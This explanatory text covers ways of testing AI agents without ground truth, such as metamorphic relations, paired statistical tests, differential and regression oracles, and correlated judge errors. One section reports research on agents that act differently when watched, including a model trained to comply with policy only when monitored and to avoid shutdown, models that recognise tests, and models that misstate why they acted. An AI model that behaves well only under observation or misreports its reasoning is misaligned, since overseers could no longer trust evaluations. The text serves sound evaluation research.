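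Relations can also be inequalities. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, which should not return more results when the user adds a keyword. Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so it satisfied this relation.

### Relations for an agent

An agent's responses include the final environment state, so a relation can compare what two runs did to the database and ignore what the agent wrote. The refund example allows several relations:

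| Change to the task | What should hold between the runs |
|---|---|
| The customer words the same request differently | The end states are equivalent |
| The booking cost $310 instead of $240 | The refund is $70 larger |
| The booking belongs to a stranger | The agent cancels it no more often |
| The prompt adds that the company keeps no logs | The agent verifies the identity equally often |

The first and last are invariance relations, which require something to stay the same. The final states of the two runs, S_f and S′_f, only have to be equivalent, since reference numbers and times differ from run to run. The evaluator can remove such fields with a function N and require N(S_f) = N(S′_f). This test doesn't require knowing whether either state is right.

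The relation about the stranger's booking is directional, since it allows a change in one direction only. More generally, if request h₂ is more harmful than request h₁, then

P(agent complies with h₂) ≤ P(agent complies with h₁)

Someone has to rank the requests by harm. This is easy for a stranger's booking, but people may disagree about two borderline requests. The requests should otherwise be alike, since an agent might refuse the milder one only because it was harder to understand.

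The weakness of the 2ᵃ program also applies to agents. An agent that always cancels both bookings, as in run C, produces equivalent end states however the customer words the request. An agent that never verifies anyone's identity satisfies the relation about logs.

Cho and colleagues measured how often a language model's wrong answer still satisfies a metamorphic relation. They tested three models on tasks such as answering questions about a text, using 36 relations and about 560,000 pairs of inputs. The data came with correct labels, so they could also check whether the model's answer to the source input was right. It was wrong in about 37 percent of the pairs, but only about 10 percent of all pairs had a wrong answer and also violated the relation. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers therefore passed, often because the model made a similar mistake on the follow-up input.

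Some of the tasks have several acceptable answers but only one label, which exaggerates the number of wrong answers. But the relations did even worse on a task where the model only had to choose among three labels. The source answer was wrong in 29 percent of pairs, and the relations flagged about a fifth of these (6 percent of all pairs). About 11 percent of all pairs violated a relation although the source answer was right. Some of these violations come from errors on the follow-up input, which the labels for the source inputs could not have revealed.

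### False alarms when a person checks the violations

Relations between sentences are seldom exact, unlike the relation for eᵃ. Cho and colleagues read a sample of 937 violations (their methods section gives the number as 967) and judged 62 percent to be real faults and 38 percent false alarms. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real faults among all violations could be higher or lower. In *From Untestable to Testable*, a column on the study, Terragni (2026) considers the false-alarm rate comparable to that of earlier metamorphic tests on language software.

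The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. One relation allows misspellings, but "What is the apitpul of Chile?" is no longer clearly the same question as "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. The software measured how similar two texts were and sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers.

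Repeating the test does not remove these errors. The researchers ran about 99,000 violated pairs nine more times, and 62 percent of them failed in at least six of the ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input failed all ten times, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. The badly altered input is the same in every repetition, so a violation that always recurs may come from a fault in the test.

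An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by comparing database states, since code can compare a refund amount exactly. Rewording the task can still change which actions are correct. "Cancel the Tuesday flight and refund it" and "Cancel the Tuesday flight if you can refund it" are close in wording, but they call for different actions when the ticket is non-refundable. A person can check the reworded requests once, and the evaluator can then reuse them for every agent.

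### A paired test for agents that behave randomly

Suppose an agent skips the identity check in 5 percent of its runs, regardless of the prompt's wording about logs. It will then skip the check in exactly one of the two runs in 9.5 percent of pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and half of those pairs will look just like pair F. The prompt is the cause in the invented example by stipulation, but an evaluator who saw only the two runs could not know that.

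For a random system, the relation has to hold between probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the agent breaks a rule under conditions one and two, the invariance relation is p₁ = p₂. To test it, an evaluator might run the agent on 200 tasks, once under each condition, and get these results:

| Number of tasks | Breaks the rule in condition two | Keeps the rule in condition two |
|---|---|---|
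| Breaks the rule in condition one | 10 | 18 |
| Keeps the rule in condition one | 4 | 168 |

The agent broke the rule in 14 percent of the runs in condition one and 7 percent in condition two. In 178 pairs it did the same thing both times, so only the other 22 bear on the difference. If the condition had no effect, each of these 22 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

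(18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 ≈ 8.9

If there were no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 8.9 about three times in a thousand. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about four in a thousand for the second probability. The estimated difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.5 to 11.5.

Pairing helps because some tasks tempt the agent more than others, and comparing each task with itself removes that variation. If the evaluator treated the same results as two unrelated sets of 200 runs, the corresponding statistic would be only 5.2. But the test will overstate the evidence if the tasks aren't independent. For example, if the 200 tasks are variants of 20 templates, one odd template can produce many of the 18 violations.

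McNemar's test also measures only the average effect. If 11 pairs differed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even if the condition made the agent worse on some tasks and better on others. To detect this, the evaluator would have to run each task several times under both conditions.

The evaluator still needs a way to tell whether each run broke the rule, such as the path check for identity verification. It need not be perfect. If it catches a share r of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the good runs, the same under both conditions, then on average

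observed difference = (r − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

With r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7. As long as the error rates are the same in every condition, the errors only shrink the difference. A language-model judge might be stricter with an agent that has just read that nobody keeps logs, so the evaluator should remove that sentence from the record the judge sees.

### ReliabilityBench

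Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, applies invariance relations to agents that book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and place orders. An action metamorphic relation, as he calls it, has two parts. One changes the description of the task, and the other specifies how the final states should be related. The changes include synonyms, a different order of constraints, another date format, irrelevant information, and a correction in the middle of the request. The final states should usually satisfy

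v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

where v is a state check that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs on 20 tasks. Gemini succeeded in 96.9 percent of runs with the original wording and 88.1 percent with the stronger set of changes. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95 to 88.8 percent. Each model had 160 runs at each level, so Gemini's fall amounts to 14 runs, and the runs covered only 20 tasks with two attempts at each. Both models are old, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current agents.

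In one task, the agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the state check tests for a confirmed reservation in his name on the $300 flight. Gupta therefore already knows the right answer, and he applies the check to both runs. The benchmark measures how robust the agent is to rewording, but it still needs ground truth.

Comparing the final states of two runs, each given a different wording of the same task, can reveal a fault without anyone knowing the correct result. If the agent booked a $500 flight under one wording and a $300 flight under the other, the comparison would detect a fault without anyone looking up the fares. However, it would miss an error made in both runs, so an agent that wrongly booked the $500 flight both times would pass.

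The success rates show only the net fall, which corresponds to 18 − 4 = 14 in the paired test, and not how many pairs changed in either direction. If some runs succeeded only after the rewording, more than 14 pairs changed.

### Agents that are tested or watched

The most important relation for safety is that an agent should behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing or watching it. If it does not, results from every other oracle may hold in the test but not in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent can also believe a task is real and still think that nobody is monitoring it, as in the second run of pair F.

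The bias can make a model's behaviour look better or worse. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

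**A direct comparison of watched and unwatched runs.** Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, measured the "oversight flip":

oversight flip = compliance rate when monitored − compliance rate when unmonitored

The agent works under a company policy that conflicts with helping the user, and a file in its environment shows whether anyone is monitoring the session. In the sales task, the policy requires the agent to recommend the Pro plan even when the free plan suits the customer. In the type-check task, the policy requires it to skip error fixes for users who don't pay. In the routing task, it must pass questions on sensitive subjects to a weaker model.

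The researchers had first trained the model, Kimi K2.6, to value helping as many people as possible and to treat rules as means to an end. They then trained it in monitored sessions only, rewarding good work and compliance. An agent that complied only when watched would have earned the same reward as one that always complied.

| Task | Monitored, before | Unmonitored, before | Flip before | Average flip after |
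|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% | 0.0% | 10 points | 95 points |
| Routing | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 points | 43 points |
| Type check | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1 point | 61 points |

"Before" and "after" refer to the reward training. The averages come from four training runs per task. Results varied a good deal between runs, and one type-check run ended with a flip of only 2 points.

These models show that the comparison can find behaviour that other tests miss. The researchers also ran the trained models on standard safety benchmarks and thought the results were unlikely to make a developer discard the models. But they chose the models' traits to make them behave differently when watched, so the flips can't be used to estimate how often ordinary models do so.

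A flip shows only that the agent's conduct depends on being watched, not which behaviour is better. When unmonitored, this agent breaks company policy and recommends the plan that suits the customer.

**Making a test hard to recognise.** Evaluators can seldom give an agent a real opportunity to do serious damage, so they usually simulate one side of the comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, and then examined whether the models could tell that the setting was a simulation.

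They took records of their own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Three Claude models then had to say which of two records came from an evaluation. With the task held constant, the models had difficulty telling the simulated run from the real one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

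The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often reasoning that such sensitive, high-stakes tasks were likely to be tests. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, and consider it partly unavoidable. A model might also suspect a test when given the same task in real use, in which case the evaluation would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

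The researchers also counted how often each model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Finding no sabotage is therefore some evidence that the models do not sabotage research in such settings, though the researchers acknowledge that a model could have passed by waiting until it was confident of not being caught.

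**Simulating deployment from real conversations.** OpenAI has the advantage of starting from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier ChatGPT models, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

To compare how recognisable each setting was, GPT-5.2 classified its own earlier runs as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, both on this measure and on two measures of how often the model reasoned about tests or oversight. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called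 "solution.py", made the traditional evaluations recognisable.

The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the larger changes in frequency among 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But it badly underestimated one kind, in which GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

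To explain such errors, the researchers compared GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in real use. This is an invariance relation because only the setting differs. The largest prediction errors came mainly from this difference, which the researchers attribute to how the simulation generated replies and reproduced tools. From the two rates alone, an evaluator could have wrongly concluded that the model behaves better in tests.

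Tools are especially hard to simulate because their outputs depend on the state of the outside world. In a separate experiment on coding agents, a second model simulated the tool outputs, and a third was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6 percent of the time. Giving the simulator a copy of the code, the original run, past tool outputs and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, though a better detector might still find differences.

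### Does the manipulation change only what the agent believes?

A comparison of watched and unwatched runs assumes that the two prompts differ only in what they lead the agent to believe about being observed. This assumption can fail in several ways.

The agent may not believe the prompt. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers told models in the system prompt that they were in real use. The models still indicated 15 to 55 percent of the time that they were in an evaluation, partly because the messages were styled like a test. When a prompt changes the agent's belief in only some runs, the effect of that belief looks smaller than it is. Suppose the sentence about logs raises the share of runs in which the agent thinks nobody is watching from 20 to 60 percent, and the rate of skipped identity checks rises by 7 percentage points. If the sentence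 affects the checks only through that belief, the effect in the runs where the belief changed is 7 / 0.4, or 17.5 points.

The sentence may also affect the agent's behaviour in other ways. An agent told that the company keeps no logs might infer that the identity check does not work, or that the company doesn't care about its own rules. In the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, the policy document also warned that a reviewer who found a breach could halt the agent's deployment, so the monitored agent was threatened as well as observed.

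The size of a flip is a poor guide to its cause. In the sales task, the control model, which had not received the training in values, complied in 47.3 percent of monitored runs and 12.1 percent of unmonitored ones. This flip of 35 points was larger than the specially trained model's 10 points at the same stage. A language-model judge attributed most of the control's compliance to following the policy, and most of the other model's to avoiding shutdown so that it could go on helping users. The judge's labels had not been validated against human ones, and how far anyone can infer a motive from behaviour is a separate problem.

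Making a test more realistic can change the test itself. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied audits in which one model plays the user and the environment for another. They had the tested model criticise each message before the auditor sent it, so that the audit would look more like real use. The tested model then had to say which of two records looked more realistic, an audit or a real conversation:

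| Model | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, so these models still recognised most audits. Souly and colleagues obtained near-chance results with older models on ordinary coding tasks, but those results do not apply to audits designed to provoke misconduct.

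The refined audits also drifted from their instructions. Concerning behaviour rose in three of the models but fell in GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it saw documented wrongdoing and could not reach a person. The refined audits no longer created that situation. Because GPT-5.5 faced different tasks in the two sets of audits, the fall does not show that it behaves better when it is less aware of a test.

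Evaluators need to check whether the manipulation worked, and asking the agent afterwards is a weak way to do so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was acting. The question itself may introduce the idea. Earlier tasks can also introduce it. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers asked each simulated character all their questions in one continuous conversation, and the characters became more aware of the evaluation as it went on. Each half of a pair should therefore start in a fresh conversation.

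A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. A model may satisfy the invariance relation even if it often mentions tests, or violate it without ever mentioning them, so the relation has to be checked by comparing the model's behaviour across runs.

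For the refund example, a better experiment would add a third condition with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, perhaps about the company's printed brochures. If that sentence also led the agent to skip the identity check, the cause would not be the absence of logs. A fourth condition could state that the company keeps no logs but that every rule still applies. The evaluator should also express the absence of logs in several ways. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did this by moving the information about monitoring to other files and to a plain sentence in the system prompt. The agent's behaviour still flipped, so it is unlikely that the agent was responding to a peculiarity of one file.

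### Testing the reasons an agent gives

The same kind of comparison can test an agent's stated reason for its behaviour, since removing the real cause should change how often the behaviour occurs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that searches a model's answers for surprising behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. For their evaluation data, they ran the model 30 times on each version of the prompt.

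Researchers asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function "randomNum(max, min)". The function multiplies a random number by the first value and adds the second, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled that code out as the cause.

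Another case contradicts a reason the model gave. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers, although it was just as famous. Fame may still have contributed, which could be tested by putting an obscure show first.

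When asked to explain their answers, models often leave out the real cause. Karvonen and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a user's own opinion or the supposed view of a Stanford professor, and selected cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. They then asked the model why it had given that answer. On moral questions with a user's opinion, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 1 percent of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B mentioned it in 9 percent of cases and Qwen3.5-397B in 38 percent.

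A model may not have special access to the causes of its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and also trained each to predict how the other's answers would change. Each model predicted the other's changes as well as the other model predicted its own. If this holds for larger models, an agent's explanation deserves about as much trust as a guess by another model that has read the same record.

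The agent in the earlier example says it skipped the identity check because the customer had already given his name. The evaluator can remove the name from the conversation, run each version 30 times, and apply the path check to each run. If the agent skips the check 24 times with the name and 3 times without it, the name is a cause. If the numbers are 24 and 23, the name makes little difference in this conversation.

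Even the second result does not fully refute the agent. The agent might have two reasons, each sufficient, so that removing only one changes nothing. The edit may also change too much. If the name is missing, the agent has to ask for it, and asking might remind it to verify the identity. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to flag edits that changed several things at once, and removed about a tenth of their test cases for this reason.

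Such an experiment can replace the agent's own account of why it acted if the evaluator can change the supposed cause alone, restart the task from the same state, and detect the behaviour in each run. The agent's account is still useful for choosing what to test. Testing for rare behaviour takes many more than 30 runs, and the system examined only behaviour that occurred in at least 30 percent of answers. An incident in a live system may be impossible to repeat.

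The method does not work when the supposed cause is a belief the agent never expressed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have acted as it did because it recognised a test without saying so. In pair F, an evaluator can delete the sentence about logs and measure the effect on the identity check, but cannot delete what the agent inferred from that sentence, because the inference is not written anywhere.

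## Differential comparisons between agents and versions

A differential comparison gives the same input to different systems, whereas a metamorphic relation compares one agent's runs on different inputs. The airline could give the refund request to two agents, or to the old and new versions of one agent, and examine the runs where they differ. As with metamorphic relations, nobody has to know the right outcome in advance.

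### Pseudo-oracles, differential testing and voting

Davis and Weyuker introduced the pseudo-oracle, an independently written second program for the same job, in 1981. They meant it for programs that people write to find an answer they don't know. If f₁ and f₂ are the two programs, the pseudo-oracle accepts the result for an input x when

f₁(x) = f₂(x)

Barr and colleagues extend this to k programs. Let m(o) be the number of programs that return the output o. An N-version oracle accepts when the most common output occurs at least t times:

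max m(o) ≥ t

Setting t = k requires all k programs to agree. When k is odd, t = (k + 1)/2 requires a majority. In N-version programming, engineers use the same vote in a live system to decide which output to act on.

Differential testing applies the idea to large numbers of generated inputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL tested compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run. The test software wrote random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, or if one compiler crashed or ran forever, a person examined the case as a possible bug. This is practical because usable compilers seldom disagree, so a computer can discard millions of uninteresting tests.

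### What a disagreement proves

If only one answer is acceptable and two systems disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison does not show which one, or whether both are.

If several answers are acceptable, two systems can disagree without either being wrong. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two correct compilers can produce different results. McKeeman's team reran each differing test with added checks for operations that violate the standard, and discarded the test if the checks found any. To ignore differences in rounding, they printed only a few digits of each decimal number.

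Agents' runs usually differ in harmless ways. The five actions in run A have 40 possible orders that follow the rule about identity checks. If two agents each picked one of these orders at random, their sequences would differ in 39 of 40 comparisons on average, and a person would have to read nearly every run.

Comparing end states removes most of these differences. The evaluator strips out reference numbers and times, as for a metamorphic relation, and compares what remains of the two databases. Designers of benchmarks with a fixed reference also choose between comparing actions and comparing end states. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that the offline test in Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, scores whether an agent reproduces a person's demonstrated actions. WebArena, OSWorld and AppWorld check the resulting state instead.

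End states can also differ legitimately, for example if the policy lets the agent choose between a card refund and a travel credit, and comparing them misses the faults in runs D and E. The evaluator can therefore compare a few events as well, such as whether the agent checked identity before making its first change and whether it tried to export data. A single difference may still be due to chance, because an agent's behaviour varies randomly between runs. The paired test for metamorphic relations works here too, with the two agents in place of the two conditions.

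### A new model against its predecessor

When a developer replaces the model in an agent, the old version's behaviour can stand in for ground truth. Testers call this a regression oracle. If Dᵢ is the oracle for version i and the developer has only fixed faults, Dᵢ can also serve for the next version. If the requirements have changed, Barr and colleagues let the new rules, ΔD, override the old oracle wherever they apply:

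Dᵢ₊₁(a) = ΔD(a) if ΔD has a verdict on a, and Dᵢ(a) otherwise

If the airline starts to accept verification by phone, ΔD covers runs with a phone call, and the old version remains the reference for all other runs.

The old version may itself be unsafe. In the table below, the evaluator compares end states, the presence of an identity check and any attempt to export data. The predecessor behaves as in run A in one column and as in run D in the other:

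| New agent's run | Predecessor did run A | Predecessor did run D | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | Different | Acceptable |
| B | Different | Different | Unacceptable |
| C | Different | Different | Unacceptable |
| D | Different | Same | Unacceptable |
| E | Different | Different | Unacceptable |

If any difference from the predecessor counts as a rejection, comparison with the careful predecessor gives the right verdict on all five runs. Comparison with the unsafe predecessor misses a violation on run D and gives a false alarm on run A, where the new agent has corrected the fault. Pair F is also a problem, because if both versions skip the check only when the prompt says the company keeps no logs, they agree under either prompt.

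Tests derived from an old version can also preserve its faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models wrote tests for short functions. When the models worked from faulty code, the share of faults their tests detected fell from 25 to about 14 percent, because the tests' expected results matched the faulty behaviour.

Even if the previous version was safe, someone has to separate intended changes from unintended ones. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes a system that does this for software. It runs the same tests on the program before and after a change, in isolated environments, and records return values, errors and running time. Fixed rules classify the clear cases, and for the rest a language model compares the recorded differences with the stated purpose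 of the change. The airline's evaluator would need a similar statement of what the new model is supposed to do differently.

Model diffing looks for systematic differences between the outputs of two models, including differences in behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods. One uses a language model to describe the differences in words, and the other looks for them in features extracted from a model's internal activity. An improved version of the first method did about as well as the second and usually found more abstract differences. An evaluator can use a finding such as "the new model asks for confirmation less often" to decide what to examine, but whether the change is unsafe depends on the policy.

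### Several models on one task

An evaluator with no trusted earlier version to compare against can run several models and treat the majority result as ground truth. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a similar method for finding faults in code, used by the tool TrickCatcher. The tool generates variants of a program and runs them on the same inputs as the original. When some variants disagree with the original, it takes the most frequent output among them as correct.

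If four of five models skip the identity check, a majority vote wrongly flags the one that performed it. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, note that correct systems can be outvoted in this way and that a failed comparison may require developers to debug several systems. To reduce shared faults, they recommend using independent teams, different algorithms and different programming languages. They also recommend rerunning the tests after each repair, because a fault shared by both systems can hide a second fault that only one of them has.

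For safety tests, an evaluator can use disagreement between models to flag runs for human review, rather than treating the majority result as correct. If one of five models leaves the database in a different final state, a person reads all five runs and may find that only the model in the minority acted carefully. This takes more time than a majority vote but avoids making a common error the standard. It still misses any violation that all five models commit.

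### Agents against human performers

An evaluator can also give the task to people and use their score, choices or rate of violations in place of ground truth. The result depends on the conditions of the comparison. In RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks that Wang and colleagues discuss, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved a lot since that study, but a comparison with people still needs a stated time budget.

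Human performers can be unsafe references too. Suppose the airline's staff skip the identity check in 3 percent of calls. An agent that also skips it in 3 percent of runs matches them but still breaks the policy. The airline can use the staff's rate to judge whether replacing them would increase violations, but not to decide whether any single run was acceptable. The risks can also differ when the rates are equal, because an attacker who finds a request that reliably makes the agent skip the check can use it thousands of times, while employees may each react differently.

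### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Pseudo-oracles and majority votes work well only if the systems rarely make the same mistake on the same input. Early supporters of N-version programming assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some also argued that developers could test safety-critical software by writing it twice and treating the output as correct when the two programs agreed.

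In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been tested several million times in earlier work.

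If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs and failures are independent, the probabilities that none, exactly one, or more than one program fails on a given input are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)
P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]
P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared course does not explain them. One condition required the programs to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at the chosen point can then be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case.

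Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had rejected independence only for this one problem and left open whether voting could still be useful. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that nobody can establish independence by experiment when failures are extremely rare. If two programs each fail independently on one in 100,000 inputs, they fail together on about one in ten billion, so a million tests would almost certainly reveal no joint failures.

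### The repetition with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification and combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

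| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Using different tools and languages gave little protection against shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most faulty programs made a mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. A vague airline policy could similarly lead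 several agents to the same misreading.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted an input as a failure if at least two of the three failed on it. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. Voting helped, but independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per group. Much of the gain came from outvoting the worst program, which caused more than half of all failures. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the size of the largest shared set, so voting removed isolated errors but barely reduced the shared one.

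Both experiments used the same specification, so the second adds little evidence about other problems. Ron and colleagues cite Hatton's partial replication on a different problem, which also found that failures were not independent.

Unequal difficulty is enough to produce this effect, even if the programmers never influence each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs then both fail with probability

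E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The probability that two programs fail on the same input is the rate expected if their failures were independent, plus a term that grows with the differences in difficulty between inputs. Suppose half the inputs are hard, and each program fails on 20 percent of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Even if the programs fail independently on any given input, each fails 10 percent of the time overall and both fail together 2 percent of the time, twice the 1 percent expected from their overall failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee give the general form of this argument.

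### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

The same problem arises when an evaluator uses a second language model to check an agent, or two judges to check each other. If each of two checkers is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

For e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The other possibilities follow:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
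|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| They disagree | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The correlated pair disagrees half as often and so looks more reliable, but when its checkers agree, they are wrong five times as often. Two programs that fail on the same input may still return different wrong answers, which a comparison would detect. If two checkers can only accept or reject, a comparison cannot detect when both are wrong about the same run, because their verdicts are always identical.

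Suppose the first checker is the airline's agent and the second is a judge. In 100 of 1,000 runs, the agent misreads the refund policy and makes a refund it should have refused. If the judge's errors were independent of the agent's, it would make the same misreading and accept 10 of these refunds. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would accept 55. The judge's overall accuracy is 90 percent in both cases, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often the second check misses an error that the first missed.

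### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Using a judge from the same model family as the agent is risky because the two may share training data and methods. The measurements suggest that a judge from another company reduces the overlap only modestly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. In the larger set, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same basic architecture with about 8 more. More accurate models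 also shared more of their errors, even across developers.

Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Such a judge is a pseudo-oracle. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that both models gave. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong.

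More recent judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They express the value of n judges as a number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a lower correlation of 0.42 on the same examples.

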